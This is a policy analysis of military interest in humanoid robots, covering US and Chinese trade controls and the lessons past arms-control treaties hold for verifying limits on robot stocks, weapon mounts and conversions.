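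American officials have stated their fears more openly when regulating imports than when buying robots. In July 2026 the United States banned imports of most new foreign humanoid models. The government said it wanted a secure robotics industry, which it called critical to "dominating on the battlefield". A robot counts as foreign unless American components make up more than 65% of its cost, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029.

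Here officials clearly gave a military reason for a policy on civilian robots. The ban also protects American manufacturers from cheaper competitors, so officials may have used the military argument partly because it was convenient. Pathak doubts the ban will work and wants more investment in domestic suppliers, though his company buys some of its parts from China and would benefit from that investment.

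### China's lead in civilian humanoids

Chinese companies dominate the humanoid market by every available estimate. BofA Global Research, whose figures Reuters used, put their share of 2025 shipments at about 95%. Vision of Humanity, summarising an argument by the technology executive Andreas Urbanski, gives a figure close to 90%, and says that Unitree and AgiBot, both Chinese, each sold more than 5,000 robots while all American manufacturers together sold fewer than 500. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) reports a Chinese share of 97% for the first three quarters of 2026.

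A 95% share means that China ships 19 humanoids for every one shipped by the rest of the world, and a 97% share means about 32. Small differences in what counts as a humanoid could account for this apparent jump in a year, because the two figures come from different sources.

The market for humanoid robots is still small. Ukraine signed contracts for more than 22,000 military ground robots in the first seven months of 2026, perhaps twice the number of humanoids that Unitree and AgiBot together sold in all of 2025. Most Chinese humanoids are not working in factories. The Straits Times notes that companies such as Unitree have sold thousands of them to universities and other robot makers for research. A few thousand research robots scattered among laboratories would be of little use to an army, and many of them are too small to carry a soldier's load.

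Military planners worry more about the factories that make robots than about humanoid soldiers. China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with 32,200 in the United States, and it makes 90 to 98% of the permanent magnets used in drone motors and robot actuators. Urbanski argues that civilian humanoids use the same batteries, sensors and actuators as the robot dogs, aircraft and boats that will do most of the robotic fighting. If so, the industry that makes humanoids could strengthen an army even if humanoids never become good soldiers.

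Suppose China ships 20,000 humanoids this year and one in ten is strong enough for military work. That gives it only 2,000 usable machines. If output doubles every year, in four years it will be shipping 320,000 a year, including 32,000 usable ones. A rival that needs five years to build its own robot industry has to decide now whether to start, based on a forecast that could easily be wrong. China's own economic planning agency has warned of a bubble in the sector. If the customers do not appear, output may fall instead, and a rival that went ahead will have spent heavily to match a force that was never built.

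Chinese military publicity makes the pessimistic forecast more believable. In December 2025 the PLA command that would carry out an invasion of Taiwan released an AI-generated film in which humanoids and robot dogs overwhelmed the island's defences. No such force exists, but Taiwanese officials can hardly ignore the film, given its source. Unitree's public pledge not to arm its robots is unlikely to reassure them much.

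Technology has also moved from military research into civilian industry. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Unitree had based its best-selling robot dogs on innovations that the US military had paid for. American planners therefore have good reason to think that military research that has helped a rival's civilian industry could return to military use.

### Export controls on both sides

On 30 November 2026 China announced its own restrictions. From 29 December, companies will need a licence to export certain legged robots and related parts, software and technologies. Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots* (2026) lists the thresholds, which differ for robots with wheels on their legs.

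| Feature | Legged robots | Wheeled-legged robots |
|---|---|---|
| Weight with batteries | At least 80 kg | At least 80 kg |
| Top speed | At least 20 km/h | At least 25 km/h |
| Range | At least 15 km | At least 25 km |
| Jumping distance | At least 60 cm | At least 100 cm |
| Obstacle height | At least 30 cm | At least 80 cm |

The rules also refer to extreme temperatures and to radio or satellite links. Press accounts do not make clear how the criteria combine. If a radio link were enough by itself, the controls would cover almost every humanoid on the market, yet UBTech, a large manufacturer, said they would not directly affect its business. The controls presumably apply only to robots that meet several of the criteria.

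China's regulators have in effect published a list of what they think makes a civilian robot useful to an army. The thresholds in the controls describe a robot that is heavy, fast and able to cross rough ground. Alex would meet the weight condition at 85 kilograms, but its stated minimum speed is only about a quarter of the threshold. The controls also cover powerful joints, dexterous hands, systems for training robots, and technology for coordinating many robots at once.

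The commerce ministry said the machines could be used for reconnaissance and bomb disposal. In Rediff's *China Imposes Export Controls On Walking Robots* (2026), Song goes further, saying people could modify humanoids into lethal weapons. So within five months, the two governments with the most at stake had both officially described civilian robots as a military concern.

The Chinese controls are the closest thing in the public record to one side responding to the other. The Straits Times calls them "tit-for-tat". But they also fit a wider trade dispute. China had already restricted exports of rare-earth metals and tunnel-boring machines, and the United States had tightened Chinese access to Nvidia's AI chips that same month. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University, thinks China is systematically controlling technologies in which its companies play a key role. If so, China might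 have restricted robots regardless of what the United States did in July.

Trade controls are an inexpensive precaution that lets a government protect its own industry, or slow a rival's, without buying any military robots. Chinese companies will bear part of the cost, and Unitree's shares fell by as much as 9.2% after the announcement.

### Programmes in other countries

Ukraine has the most ambitious timetable. In *Ukraine’s former defense minister launches ‘Manhattan Project’ for killer robots* (Livingstone, 2026), Mykhailo Fedorov, the former minister, said he hoped to have robots resembling humanoids at the front within six months and to carry out an attack without infantry within a year. Given how Alex and Phantom have performed, six months looks very optimistic. An order on that schedule would come before the technology worked, but Ukraine is under attack and would be ordering in the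 hope of saving soldiers it is losing now, rather than as a precaution.

Israel may be another customer. LeBlanc said in November 2026 that Foundation was talking to the Israeli army about using humanoids for patrols and combat in the tunnels under Gaza. Israel's defence ministry declined to comment. Given Foundation's other announcements, it is reasonable to wait for a signed contract before counting Israel as a customer.

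South Korea's position depends a good deal on a civilian company, the car maker Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics. According to La Nouvelle Tribune, Hyundai plans to put more than 25,000 Atlas robots into its own and Kia's factories by 2028, and to be able to make 30,000 a year. If it keeps to that schedule, it could own the largest stock of strong humanoids outside China, probably spread across several countries. Chinese planners might then worry about a rival's civilian robots, as American planners do today.

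### Other reasons for buying robots

Armies might buy humanoids simply because companies have started selling them. This explanation, commercial spillover, fits the PLA's tender of May 2025 well, since the tender was for one robot with training included, an order any university laboratory might place. It also fits the timing, because military interest grew in 2024 and 2025 as the civilian industry did. It explains the terrain data less well, and it does not explain why a weapons manufacturer would put armour on a humanoid and teach it to place explosives.

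Shrinking populations give governments a slower-acting reason to buy robots. Urbanski cites projections that China will have 250 million fewer people by 2050 and a workforce at least a quarter smaller. Russia has had about 1.4 million soldiers killed or wounded in Ukraine, and Germany is struggling to find enough volunteers to reach its target of 260,000 troops. These pressures would lead an army to buy labour-saving machines even if its rivals had no robots, but it would buy them gradually and start with supply and guard duties. A sudden order for thousands of assault robots would need another explanation.

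Armies have learned from the war in Ukraine that robots can be useful in large numbers. Defense One quotes Chinese writers who argue that one humanoid can do little in an attack but a large group could do much more. Yet the robots proven in Ukraine are cheap wheeled and tracked vehicles. An army that was only copying Ukraine would buy those, as the Pentagon has more or less begun to do. Juo-Min Chou, a researcher at a Taiwanese defence institute, told Reuters that tracked, wheeled and four-legged machines are generally cheaper and easier to deploy for simple supply and reconnaissance missions. China's interest in humanoids must therefore have some additional cause.

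Industrial policy probably explains much of the Chinese military's interest in humanoid robots. According to Defense One, seven Chinese ministries put humanoids first on a list of innovative products in 2024, and the industry ministry has published a plan for developing them. Officials who want to show support for a national priority have good reason to find military uses for humanoids. The American import ban has similarly mixed motives.

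A more worrying explanation is that China wants the robots for a war over Taiwan. One Chinese author quoted by Defense One wrote that the biggest obstacle to taking Taiwan would be losses in street fighting, and saw humanoids as a way to reduce them. That author wants the robots for China's own plans, not as a precaution against anyone else's. One author does not set policy, but the NUDT study of clearing a building fits the same purpose. A Chinese robot force would be just as dangerous to Taiwan whether China built it to save soldiers' lives, to support an industry, or out of fear.

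A rival can therefore react without knowing which explanation is correct. If the United States or Taiwan buys robots because Chinese factories could supply an army, that is a precautionary build-up, even if the factories exist entirely for commercial reasons.

### Whether this is an arms race

Paul Scharre, who wrote *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, doubts that military AI competition should be called an arms race. Political scientists usually reserve the term for rivals that drive each other to expand their forces or military spending unusually fast. In his October 2025 interview with Rodriguez, Scharre said that AI accounts for only about 1% of the US defence budget. He prefers to call the contest between the United States and China an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to the armed forces that work out how to use the technology, regardless of who gets it first.

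Kempkey and colleagues disagree and think arms-race dynamics in military AI are already visible. They are referring to drones and other AI systems tested in current wars, and they point to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea sharing what they learn. States can push each other to adopt weapons faster without spending an abnormal share of their budgets, so part of the disagreement is about how broadly to define "race".

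The 2026 figures for humanoids support Scharre. All the American humanoid contracts and prizes in the table total about $30 million. That is 0.003% of a defence budget of roughly $1 trillion, and the money is spread over several years. The largest Chinese sum on record is far smaller. Neither country has publicly ordered humanoids in the hundreds, and neither seems to have timed a purchase to match the other's. Both are hedging through research, prototypes and protection for their own manufacturers.

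His 1% figure is less persuasive as a general argument, because it measures the level of spending and an arms race depends on growth. A real race would look small at the beginning. If spending on AI doubled every year while the rest of the budget stayed the same, its share would rise from 1% to nearly 8% in three years. The figure also leaves out spending by private companies, which in robotics pay for most of the factories that an army might one day use.

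Scharre also says in the same interview that planes, ships and tanks are easy to count, but that rivals will find it much harder to judge each other's strength as military capability depends more on software. A build-up in robots might therefore begin with training data and control software, which cost little and leave few traces in a budget. The PLA's $300,000 data system could be a minor research project or an early part of such a build-up, and it is impossible to tell which from the price.

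## How past treaties limited weapons with civilian twins

Governments that wanted to prevent a build-up of military robots would have to agree which machines to count and how to check the count. They have faced this problem before, with merchant ships that could carry guns, airliners that could become bombers and factories that could make artillery. Some of the resulting treaties worked for years, but other negotiations failed because neither side would accept the inspections the other needed.

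### Comparing 24 technologies

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) made the broadest comparison. They listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms since the industrial revolution, from rifles to cyber weapons, and rated each on two variables.

Distinguishability here means how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, whereas Jervis was concerned with telling offensive weapons from defensive ones. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian drones. When military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, states need closer monitoring to detect cheating.

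Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. High integration makes monitoring riskier for the inspected country, because an inspector who comes to check one weapon may learn about others that share its parts, factory or base. Uranium enrichment is less integrated, so an inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about the country's tanks.

Some technologies changed over time, so the 24 technologies produce 29 cases.

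| | Niche technology | Widespread technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. States reached agreements on both. | 16 cases, including warships, tanks and aircraft. Limits are common, but states avoid inspections or restrict them. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases. States limited nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons, but not early rockets, early rifles or hypersonic vehicles. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The only real limit is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. |

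Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone". Five cases is a small sample, and the researchers who devised the theory also rated the technologies. Motor vehicles add little support for the theory because governments have had almost no reason to limit cars and pickup trucks.

The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban weapons that attack satellites. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators kept asking to include the American Space Shuttle in the ban, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might reveal too much about other military and civilian uses of space. Hostility alone can't explain why the satellite talks failed, because the same two governments agreed in 1987 to eliminate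 a whole class of missiles, with inspections.

### Where robots fit

Vaynman and Volpe did not rate humanoids. They also did not rate unmanned ground vehicles separately, because they saw these as extensions of cars or armoured vehicles. Several treaties limit armoured vehicles, but none limits ordinary motor vehicles, even though armies and rebels often mount machine guns on Toyota pickups.

A humanoid robot is closer to the pickup, because both have a commercial body useful for many jobs and a removable weapon. The table applies the study's criteria to general-purpose robots.

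| Criterion | Evidence on robots | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Physical features | Civilian and military humanoids can share limbs, sensors and computers. Armour or a fixed gun mount would give a military one away. | Hard to tell apart, unless armies need those additions |
| Development | Armies draw on the same motors, batteries and AI models as industry. | Hard to tell apart |
| Deployment | A robot moving boxes does the same work in a depot as in a warehouse. Assault training looks different. | Hard for support work, easier for combat |
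| Speed of conversion | Perhaps an afternoon for loading lorries, and much longer for combat. | Mixed |
| Military use | Prototypes and trials. | Niche now, possibly widespread later |
| Civilian use | Thousands of machines, many of them in research laboratories. | Niche now, possibly widespread later |

On this evidence, general-purpose robots are still niche, but their military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart, which puts them in the same group as nuclear technology. If manufacturers meet even part of their targets, robots will become common enough to move into the dead zone.

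The rating for distinguishability is the more debatable of the two. A robot that has to survive shrapnel and jamming may need armour and secure radios that no warehouse operator would pay for. Military and civilian rockets diverged in this way. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. By about 1970 it was putting missiles in hardened silos, while space rockets grew larger and stayed on open pads. If combat robots also diverge from civilian ones, they will be more like tanks, which states have managed to limit. But support robots would probably remain identical to civilian ones, as would any humanoid dexterous enough to use an ordinary rifle.

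In 1987, when almost all serious drones were military, a group of governments agreed to restrict exports of drones that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Small commercial drones then became cheap and capable, and by 2012 the restrictions covered only 7% of the drone systems on the market. A robot treaty written around today's machines could go out of date just as quickly. China's new export thresholds for legged robots, such as a weight of at least 80 kilograms, have the same weakness, since a lighter robot may one day do the same job.

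For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do with them instead of what they own. Other countries can detect an attack more easily than they can tell what a warehouse is for, but they can respond only after the damage is done.

### Why inspections can sink a deal

An inspection strict enough to reassure one side may reveal more than the other can safely show. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency–security trade-off. In their model, one state monitors another that might arm secretly. A deal can work only if monitoring is good enough that the monitored state would expect to be caught cheating, but does not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to break the deal and use what it had learned.

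Suppose a country would gain 30 from cheating undetected and lose 20 if caught. It will keep its word only if the chance of detection is above 60%. Its rival values the deal at 10 but could exploit what its inspectors learn, gaining up to 15 in proportion to the chance of detection. At 60%, those secrets would be worth 9, less than the deal, so the rival has no reason to break it. Above about 67%, they would be worth more than the deal, so the two sides can agree on any level of monitoring between 60% and about 67%.

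If the factories also make parts for missiles, the secrets are worth up to 25, and the rival will respect the deal only if inspections catch no more than 40% of violations. That is too few to deter cheating, so no level of inspection would make a deal hold, even though both countries would still be better off with one.

In the model, if inspections revealed nothing except whether each side was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The two sides could agree to more monitoring, so neither would have to trust the other. This is more hopeful than the assurance game, in which fear alone can lead peaceful states to arm.

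The model assumes that monitoring sometimes misses a violation but never reports one that did not happen. With robots, an inspector could easily mistake a new warehouse fleet for a military reserve. The model also treats the cost of inspectors as negligible, which is reasonable for a few missile plants but perhaps not for robots spread across an entire economy.

Iraq in the 1990s shows how the trade-off can lead to war. Inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. But he also lived in them, and the United States was trying to organise his overthrow. The office in charge of hiding Iraq's weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Coe and Vaynman argue that he obstructed inspectors mainly to protect himself, and that American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he still had banned weapons. The United States found none after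 it invaded in 2003.

Negotiators have sometimes found ways to make inspections less revealing. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept such inspections at their own plants either. The treaty the two countries signed in 1987 gave inspectors continuous access to far fewer places. At one Soviet factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The inspections ended after a fixed period.

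A similar sensor would not help much with robots if the permitted and banned machines had identical bodies. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention offers a closer comparison, because industry uses many toxic chemicals that could also kill soldiers. Under that treaty, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. By the same reasoning, an army with 200 humanoids at its supply depots might be within the rules, while one with 50,000 and too little supply work to occupy them would have to justify the number.

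Armies rarely use chemical weapons, so inspectors in a chemical plant learn little about the rest of a country's forces. Trade secrets were a bigger concern, and chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect them. A robot treaty might work similarly if civilian humanoids became common but armies used few of them. The treaty would be much harder to make work if armies used humanoids throughout their forces.

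### German factories after the First World War

The inspectors who enforced the Treaty of Versailles faced a problem much like separating military robots from civilian ones. The treaty limited the German army to 100,000 men, banned tanks and military aircraft, and allowed Germany to make arms only in factories the Allies approved. Inspectors therefore had to count soldiers and weapons and also judge what thousands of factories could make.

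Vaynman and Volpe, drawing on the historian Richard Shuster, describe how inspectors in Germany after the First World War had orders to separate general-purpose machinery from machinery built specially for war, such as lathes for boring gun barrels. Many of the country's 7,000 factories, and much of their machinery, could make both military and civilian goods. The German government said it needed this machinery to earn money for reparations. Much of the equipment stayed in place, so inspectors had to keep returning without warning to check whether factories had switched back to weapons. The arms company Rheinmetall still produced artillery under cover of railway work.

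Inspectors have much more to check when a treaty covers general-purpose machinery. If a team visits one factory each working day, or 250 a year, it takes 28 teams to visit 7,000 factories once a year. Visiting 100,000 workplaces that use humanoids once a year would take 400 teams, and owners would still have nearly a year between visits to use the machines for something else.

British and French officials nevertheless thought the inspections had worked. Coe and Vaynman found that Britain worried about losing the ability to monitor German rearmament as the Allies withdrew their inspectors, and that even the French, who wanted strict enforcement, accepted that such supervision could verify compliance. Rheinmetall's evasion does not contradict their judgement, because inspectors may miss some hidden guns and still make it very hard to equip a large army in secret.

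Allied inspectors left Germany in 1927. The German army called its early tank prototypes tractors and tested them in the Soviet Union. Hitler openly rejected the Treaty of Versailles's military limits in 1935, and the Allies did not enforce them. By then the main problem was that nobody was willing to act on the violations, and more inspectors would not have solved that.

Germany had accepted this supervision only because it had lost the war. When the powers discussed general limits on armies and air forces, Britain resisted inspections of its own forces, partly because it wanted to hide how dangerously low its stocks of war material were. The United States feared what Japan might learn from inspections about the defences of the Philippines. Like Britain and the United States, a country with a large robot industry could refuse inspections to protect its military secrets.

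### Merchant ships with room for guns

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the total tonnage of their battleships and aircraft carriers, as well as the size and gun calibre of individual warships. The treaty did not provide for inspections. Each government relied on spies, naval attachés and newspapers, which was enough because a battleship takes years to build in a shipyard that many people can see. States could therefore check compliance without opening themselves to inspection, which avoided the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

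Article XIV also banned peacetime preparations to arm merchant ships for use as warships, except that owners could stiffen the decks to take guns of up to six inches in calibre. Battleships could carry 16-inch guns, so a merchant ship converted under this exception could fight raiders or submarines but would have little chance against a battleship. In November 1939 the *Rawalpindi*, a British liner with old six-inch guns, met two German battleships and sank within an hour.

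Governments could model a robot treaty on this rule by accepting that civilian robots have some military value and banning only the preparations that would make large numbers of them useful in combat, such as built-in gun mounts or protected wiring for weapons. This would work best if converted robots were much weaker than purpose-built ones, as converted liners were. But a humanoid with good hands might need no preparation at all, unlike a ship, which needs stiffened decks to fire a heavy gun safely.

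The limits on battleships held fairly well until the treaty expired at the end of 1936. Spies could not detect small excesses in tonnage, but the British Admiralty expected them to detect any large enough to matter. The navies put much of their effort into heavy cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number, and built them to the maximum size. A limit on humanoids could similarly push armies towards wheeled robots with arms.

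In the 1930s Japan also built naval support ships designed for later conversion into aircraft carriers. After the treaty ended, its navy subsidised two ocean liners designed for the same conversion, and both entered service as carriers in 1942. A government could similarly use subsidies to shape a civilian robot's design years before it needed the robot for war.

Disguise at sea also put real civilians in danger. In the First World War, Britain used armed ships disguised as merchant vessels to lure German submarines to the surface. Vaynman and Volpe note that these decoys contributed to the start of unrestricted submarine warfare, in which submarines attacked merchant ships without warning. Armed humanoids disguised as delivery robots could likewise draw attacks on real delivery robots.

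The governments at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 limited warships but not military aircraft. British officials pointed out that little separated civil from military aviation, and the Americans ruled out direct limits because nobody could verify where the civilian industry ended. Robot factories today are probably more like the aircraft factories of 1922 than the shipyards.

### Making bombers look different

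The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, limited each side to a combined total of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250. Aircraft that looked like heavy bombers but did other jobs did not count toward the limit if they had "functionally related observable differences", visible features showing that they could not do a heavy bomber's work. A tanker with no bomb-bay doors, for example, cannot drop bombs. The Soviet Union agreed to make such changes to 31 Myasishchev bombers that it used as tankers.

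Each country used its own satellites and other intelligence to check compliance, and the treaty banned deliberate concealment that would interfere with this. American engineers also added a curved fairing to the wings of B-52s that carried cruise missiles, so that Soviet satellites could identify them. The fairing did not limit what the aircraft could do. It was useful because the United States wanted those bombers to be counted correctly, but a similar label on a robot would not stop its owner from misusing an unlabelled one.

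A functional difference would be better. A robot with a simple clamp instead of fingers could not easily fire a rifle, and one that had to stay plugged into a wall could not be used in an invasion. But an owner might replace the clamp or add a battery in minutes, much less time than it takes to rebuild a bomber, and satellites could not observe work done inside a warehouse. A useful difference would have to be part of the robot's frame or joints, and manufacturers might object that it also made the robot worse at civilian work.

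SALT II never entered into force because the US Senate did not approve it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments said they would observe it anyway, and broadly did so until the United States deliberately exceeded one of its limits in 1986. Each accused the other of violations, mostly involving missiles, and the rule for telling bombers apart was not the reason the treaty ended.

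Two explanations of why missile limits became possible in the 1970s suggest different solutions for robots. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe emphasise the growing difference between missiles and space rockets, because American intelligence had found the main Soviet launch sites by 1962 but could not tell their military and civilian roles apart. Both changes probably helped. But if Vaynman and Volpe are right, better surveillance of robot factories will achieve little while military and civilian robots remain the same machines.

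### Look-alikes and disarmed trainers

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe has the most detailed rules for machines that resemble weapons. It allowed NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact each to have 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. Its members exchanged detailed lists of their equipment and let foreign inspectors visit at short notice, though the treaty restricted when and where inspectors could go.

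Armies also use the bodies of armoured personnel carriers for other jobs, such as carrying radios, and the treaty called these vehicles look-alikes. A look-alike could not have a gun of 20 millimetres or more, and it had to be built or altered so that it could not carry an infantry squad. Look-alikes did not count towards the limits, but states still had to report them. These rules prevented an army from avoiding the limits by relabelling its troop carriers as radio vehicles.

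A robot treaty could copy this arrangement by requiring armies to declare their supply humanoids without counting them as weapons. In a vehicle, an inspector can see whether radio equipment fills the space where soldiers would sit. But the evidence that a humanoid is only for supply work may be in its software, which an inspector would need technical tools to check.

A separate protocol covered two-seat training versions of combat aircraft. Because these could carry weapons, they counted as combat aircraft unless their owners disarmed them. The protocol listed the eligible Soviet-designed models and allowed up to 550 aircraft to be removed from the count. Technicians had to remove the weapon mounts, weapon control panels and aiming equipment, and other members could inspect the disarmed aircraft.

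This is the best precedent for converting a military robot back to civilian use, because it specified the conversion work and let others check it. But it applied only to a few hundred aircraft of known models. Those aircraft would need new hardware before they could be used in combat again, while a disarmed robot might need only a rifle and a software download.

The treaty's members destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons, and inspectors checked the process. Before the treaty took effect, the Soviet Union tried to exploit its definitions by transferring three entire army divisions to coastal defence and claiming that their equipment was exempt. Other governments held up ratification until Moscow gave way in 1991. The transfer was easy to spot because the divisions still had their tanks. A ministry that moved 10,000 humanoids from the army to a state-owned delivery company could be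 harder to catch, because the robots might actually be used to deliver parcels.

### How the treaties ended

The European treaty collapsed because of political disputes, even though its inspections worked. Russia objected to NATO's expansion, and NATO countries declined to ratify an updated version of the treaty because Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova. Russia stopped sharing data and accepting inspections in December 2007, and NATO members stopped sharing data with Russia in 2011. Russia formally withdrew on 7 November 2023, about 20 months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and NATO members then suspended their own participation.

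The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists the treaty among several abandoned agreements that had stabilised competition between East and West. Another was the 1987 missile treaty, which had solved its inspection problem neatly. Its inspections ended in 2001, and the United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

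Recent withdrawals from the landmine ban show a different weakness. More than 160 countries joined the 1997 Ottawa Convention, which prohibits anti-personnel mines, but Russia, China and the United States did not. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave, and all five withdrawals had taken effect by the end of February 2026. All five countries border Russia and wanted mines to defend themselves against it, because it had never accepted the ban and was using mines in Ukraine.

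The withdrawals show that a small state may give up a weapon when it feels safe and want it back when it does not, especially if the weapon helps the defender. A robot treaty without China or the United States would be vulnerable for the same reason. Better verification would not have prevented the withdrawals, since nobody doubted that Russia had mines. The mine treaty also avoided the main difficulty with robots, because anti-personnel mines have almost no civilian use.

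States usually have to give notice before they leave a treaty, so that others have time to respond. The Washington treaty required two years' notice, the landmine ban requires six months and the European treaty required 150 days, or about 21 weeks. In the earlier example, a country with 20,000 suitable civilian humanoids converted them in 20 weeks at the slower rate and four at the faster one. Under the European rule, that country could legally announce its withdrawal, prepare without converting any robots, and have its whole force ready soon after its obligations ended. A robot treaty would need a longer notice period, or limits on the stored weapons and parts that make fast conversion possible.

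### The weapons nobody tried to limit

Past treaties are a biased sample of what governments might have agreed to. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, or roughly three every four years. States made these agreements about weapons they were willing to limit, often after a war or when a build-up had become too expensive. The agreements are therefore much weaker evidence about weapons that governments badly wanted to keep.

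Sceptics think this explains most of the apparent success of arms control. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that hostile states will not limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals, and that Washington tends to overlook violations to keep an agreement alive. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the milder point that both sides have to be open to a deal before the technical problems of verification matter.

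Selection alone could also produce the dead zone. If verification made no difference, and governments wanted to limit only one in five technologies that were widespread and had military and civilian versions that were hard to tell apart, five cases would produce about one treaty, which is what Vaynman and Volpe found. They recognise this problem and excluded technologies such as semiconductors and electricity, which states had little reason to restrict, even though including them would have strengthened the results. The failed talks on satellite weapons are the best answer to the objection, because governments did want a limit and left records of why they could not get one.

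The sceptics' view is too sweeping. Five rivals limited battleships, the most important weapons of their day. According to War on the Rocks, states have reached agreements in both tense and calm periods. Vaynman argues that political upheaval in a rival state can help, because a government that was sure its rival would cheat becomes less certain and may risk a deal with strict monitoring. The 1987 missile treaty, which came as Gorbachev was changing Soviet policy, fits this pattern.

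Governments also negotiate for different reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims, disarmament, stability and advantage, and shows that the Nixon administration pursued all three in the 1972 treaty on missile defences. In robotics, the search for advantage could make a deal difficult, because the United States and China could each sincerely propose a treaty that the other had good reason to refuse. The United States would gain most from a limit on stocks of humanoids or the factories that make them, where China has an enormous lead. China might prefer to limit advanced military software and leave its factories alone.

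## Technical means of verifying limits on robots

A limit on stocks of humanoids would suit the United States, while a limit on military software might suit China. The limit on stocks is much easier to verify because inspectors can count machines in a warehouse, but two identical robots may run very different programs. A treaty could also limit weapon mounts, factory output or onboard computers. For each limit, governments would want to know what inspectors would see, what secrets they might learn, and how quickly a country could break the agreement.

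### Counting robots

A treaty that caps the number of robots has to define which robots count. It might cover every mobile robot with arms that can carry at least 15 kilograms, which would include Alex and Atlas but leave out Unitree's much weaker G1. Inspectors could test whether a robot can carry that weight. They would also have to examine its motors, because a manufacturer could use software to restrict how much a strong robot lifts.

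Each owner would then declare how many robots it had and where it kept them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how nuclear inspectors have used such declarations together with unique identifiers for individual items. If inspectors attached a hard-to-copy tag to every declared robot, any untagged robot they found would be evidence of cheating, so they could detect a violation without counting every robot in the country.

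A count would reveal where an army keeps its robots and how many each unit has. Armies might accept this. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. A company might object more strongly if its competitors could learn from the figures how far it had automated its warehouses.

A cap on military robots alone could fail in a day if the government ordered a state-owned company to hand over its fleet, whereas a cap on all robots takes a long time to undo because the country has to build more machines. A useful count therefore has to include civilian robots, which makes it much larger than anything inspectors have tried before. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, reports that members of the chemical weapons treaty have declared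 97 production facilities and that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors over 700 nuclear facilities. A country with a large robot industry might have humanoids in 100,000 workplaces.

### Looking for weapon mounts

A treaty could limit the hardware that arms robots rather than the robots themselves. Inspectors would look for gun brackets, strengthened wrists or shoulders, and a firing interface, the circuit that lets a robot's computer fire the gun.

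This would give them physical evidence, which arms control has usually depended on. Fujimoto and Benz cite the neutron measurements that distinguished look-alike missiles under the 1987 treaty. They argue that AI systems have no equivalent, because methods for interpreting neural networks do not yet give conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept. A gun bracket avoids this problem because engineers from rival countries could look at it and agree on what it was.

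Inspecting a civilian robot for weapon mounts would reveal little else about it. The same inspection of a military robot could reveal which weapons it carried and how well its armour protected it, so an army might cover the parts that the treaty did not limit.

How quickly an owner could rearm a robot depends on its design. If the frame already has suitable attachment points, a mechanic might bolt on a weapon mount in minutes. Strengthening a weak frame could take days in a workshop. But a treaty that limited only mounts would become useless once robots could use an ordinary rifle with their hands.

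### Sampling a large stock

Inspectors would need to examine only a random sample of the declared robots. If a country has secretly converted a share *c* of its stock, the chance that *n* random checks all miss the converted robots is (1 − *c*)*ⁿ*. If 5% are converted, the chance that 59 checks miss them all is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so the inspectors have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

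| Share converted | Converted robots in a stock of 100,000 | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 59 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 100 | About 3,000 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the stock, so 59 would be enough for 10,000 robots or for a million. This partly answers RAND's concern that inspections might not scale to so many civilian machines, though inspectors would still need a list of the robots' locations and permission to enter them.

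*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) applies similar arithmetic to the production of secure AI chips. If a country slipped 1,000 compromised chips into a factory's output, thoroughly testing one in every thousand chips would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of them.

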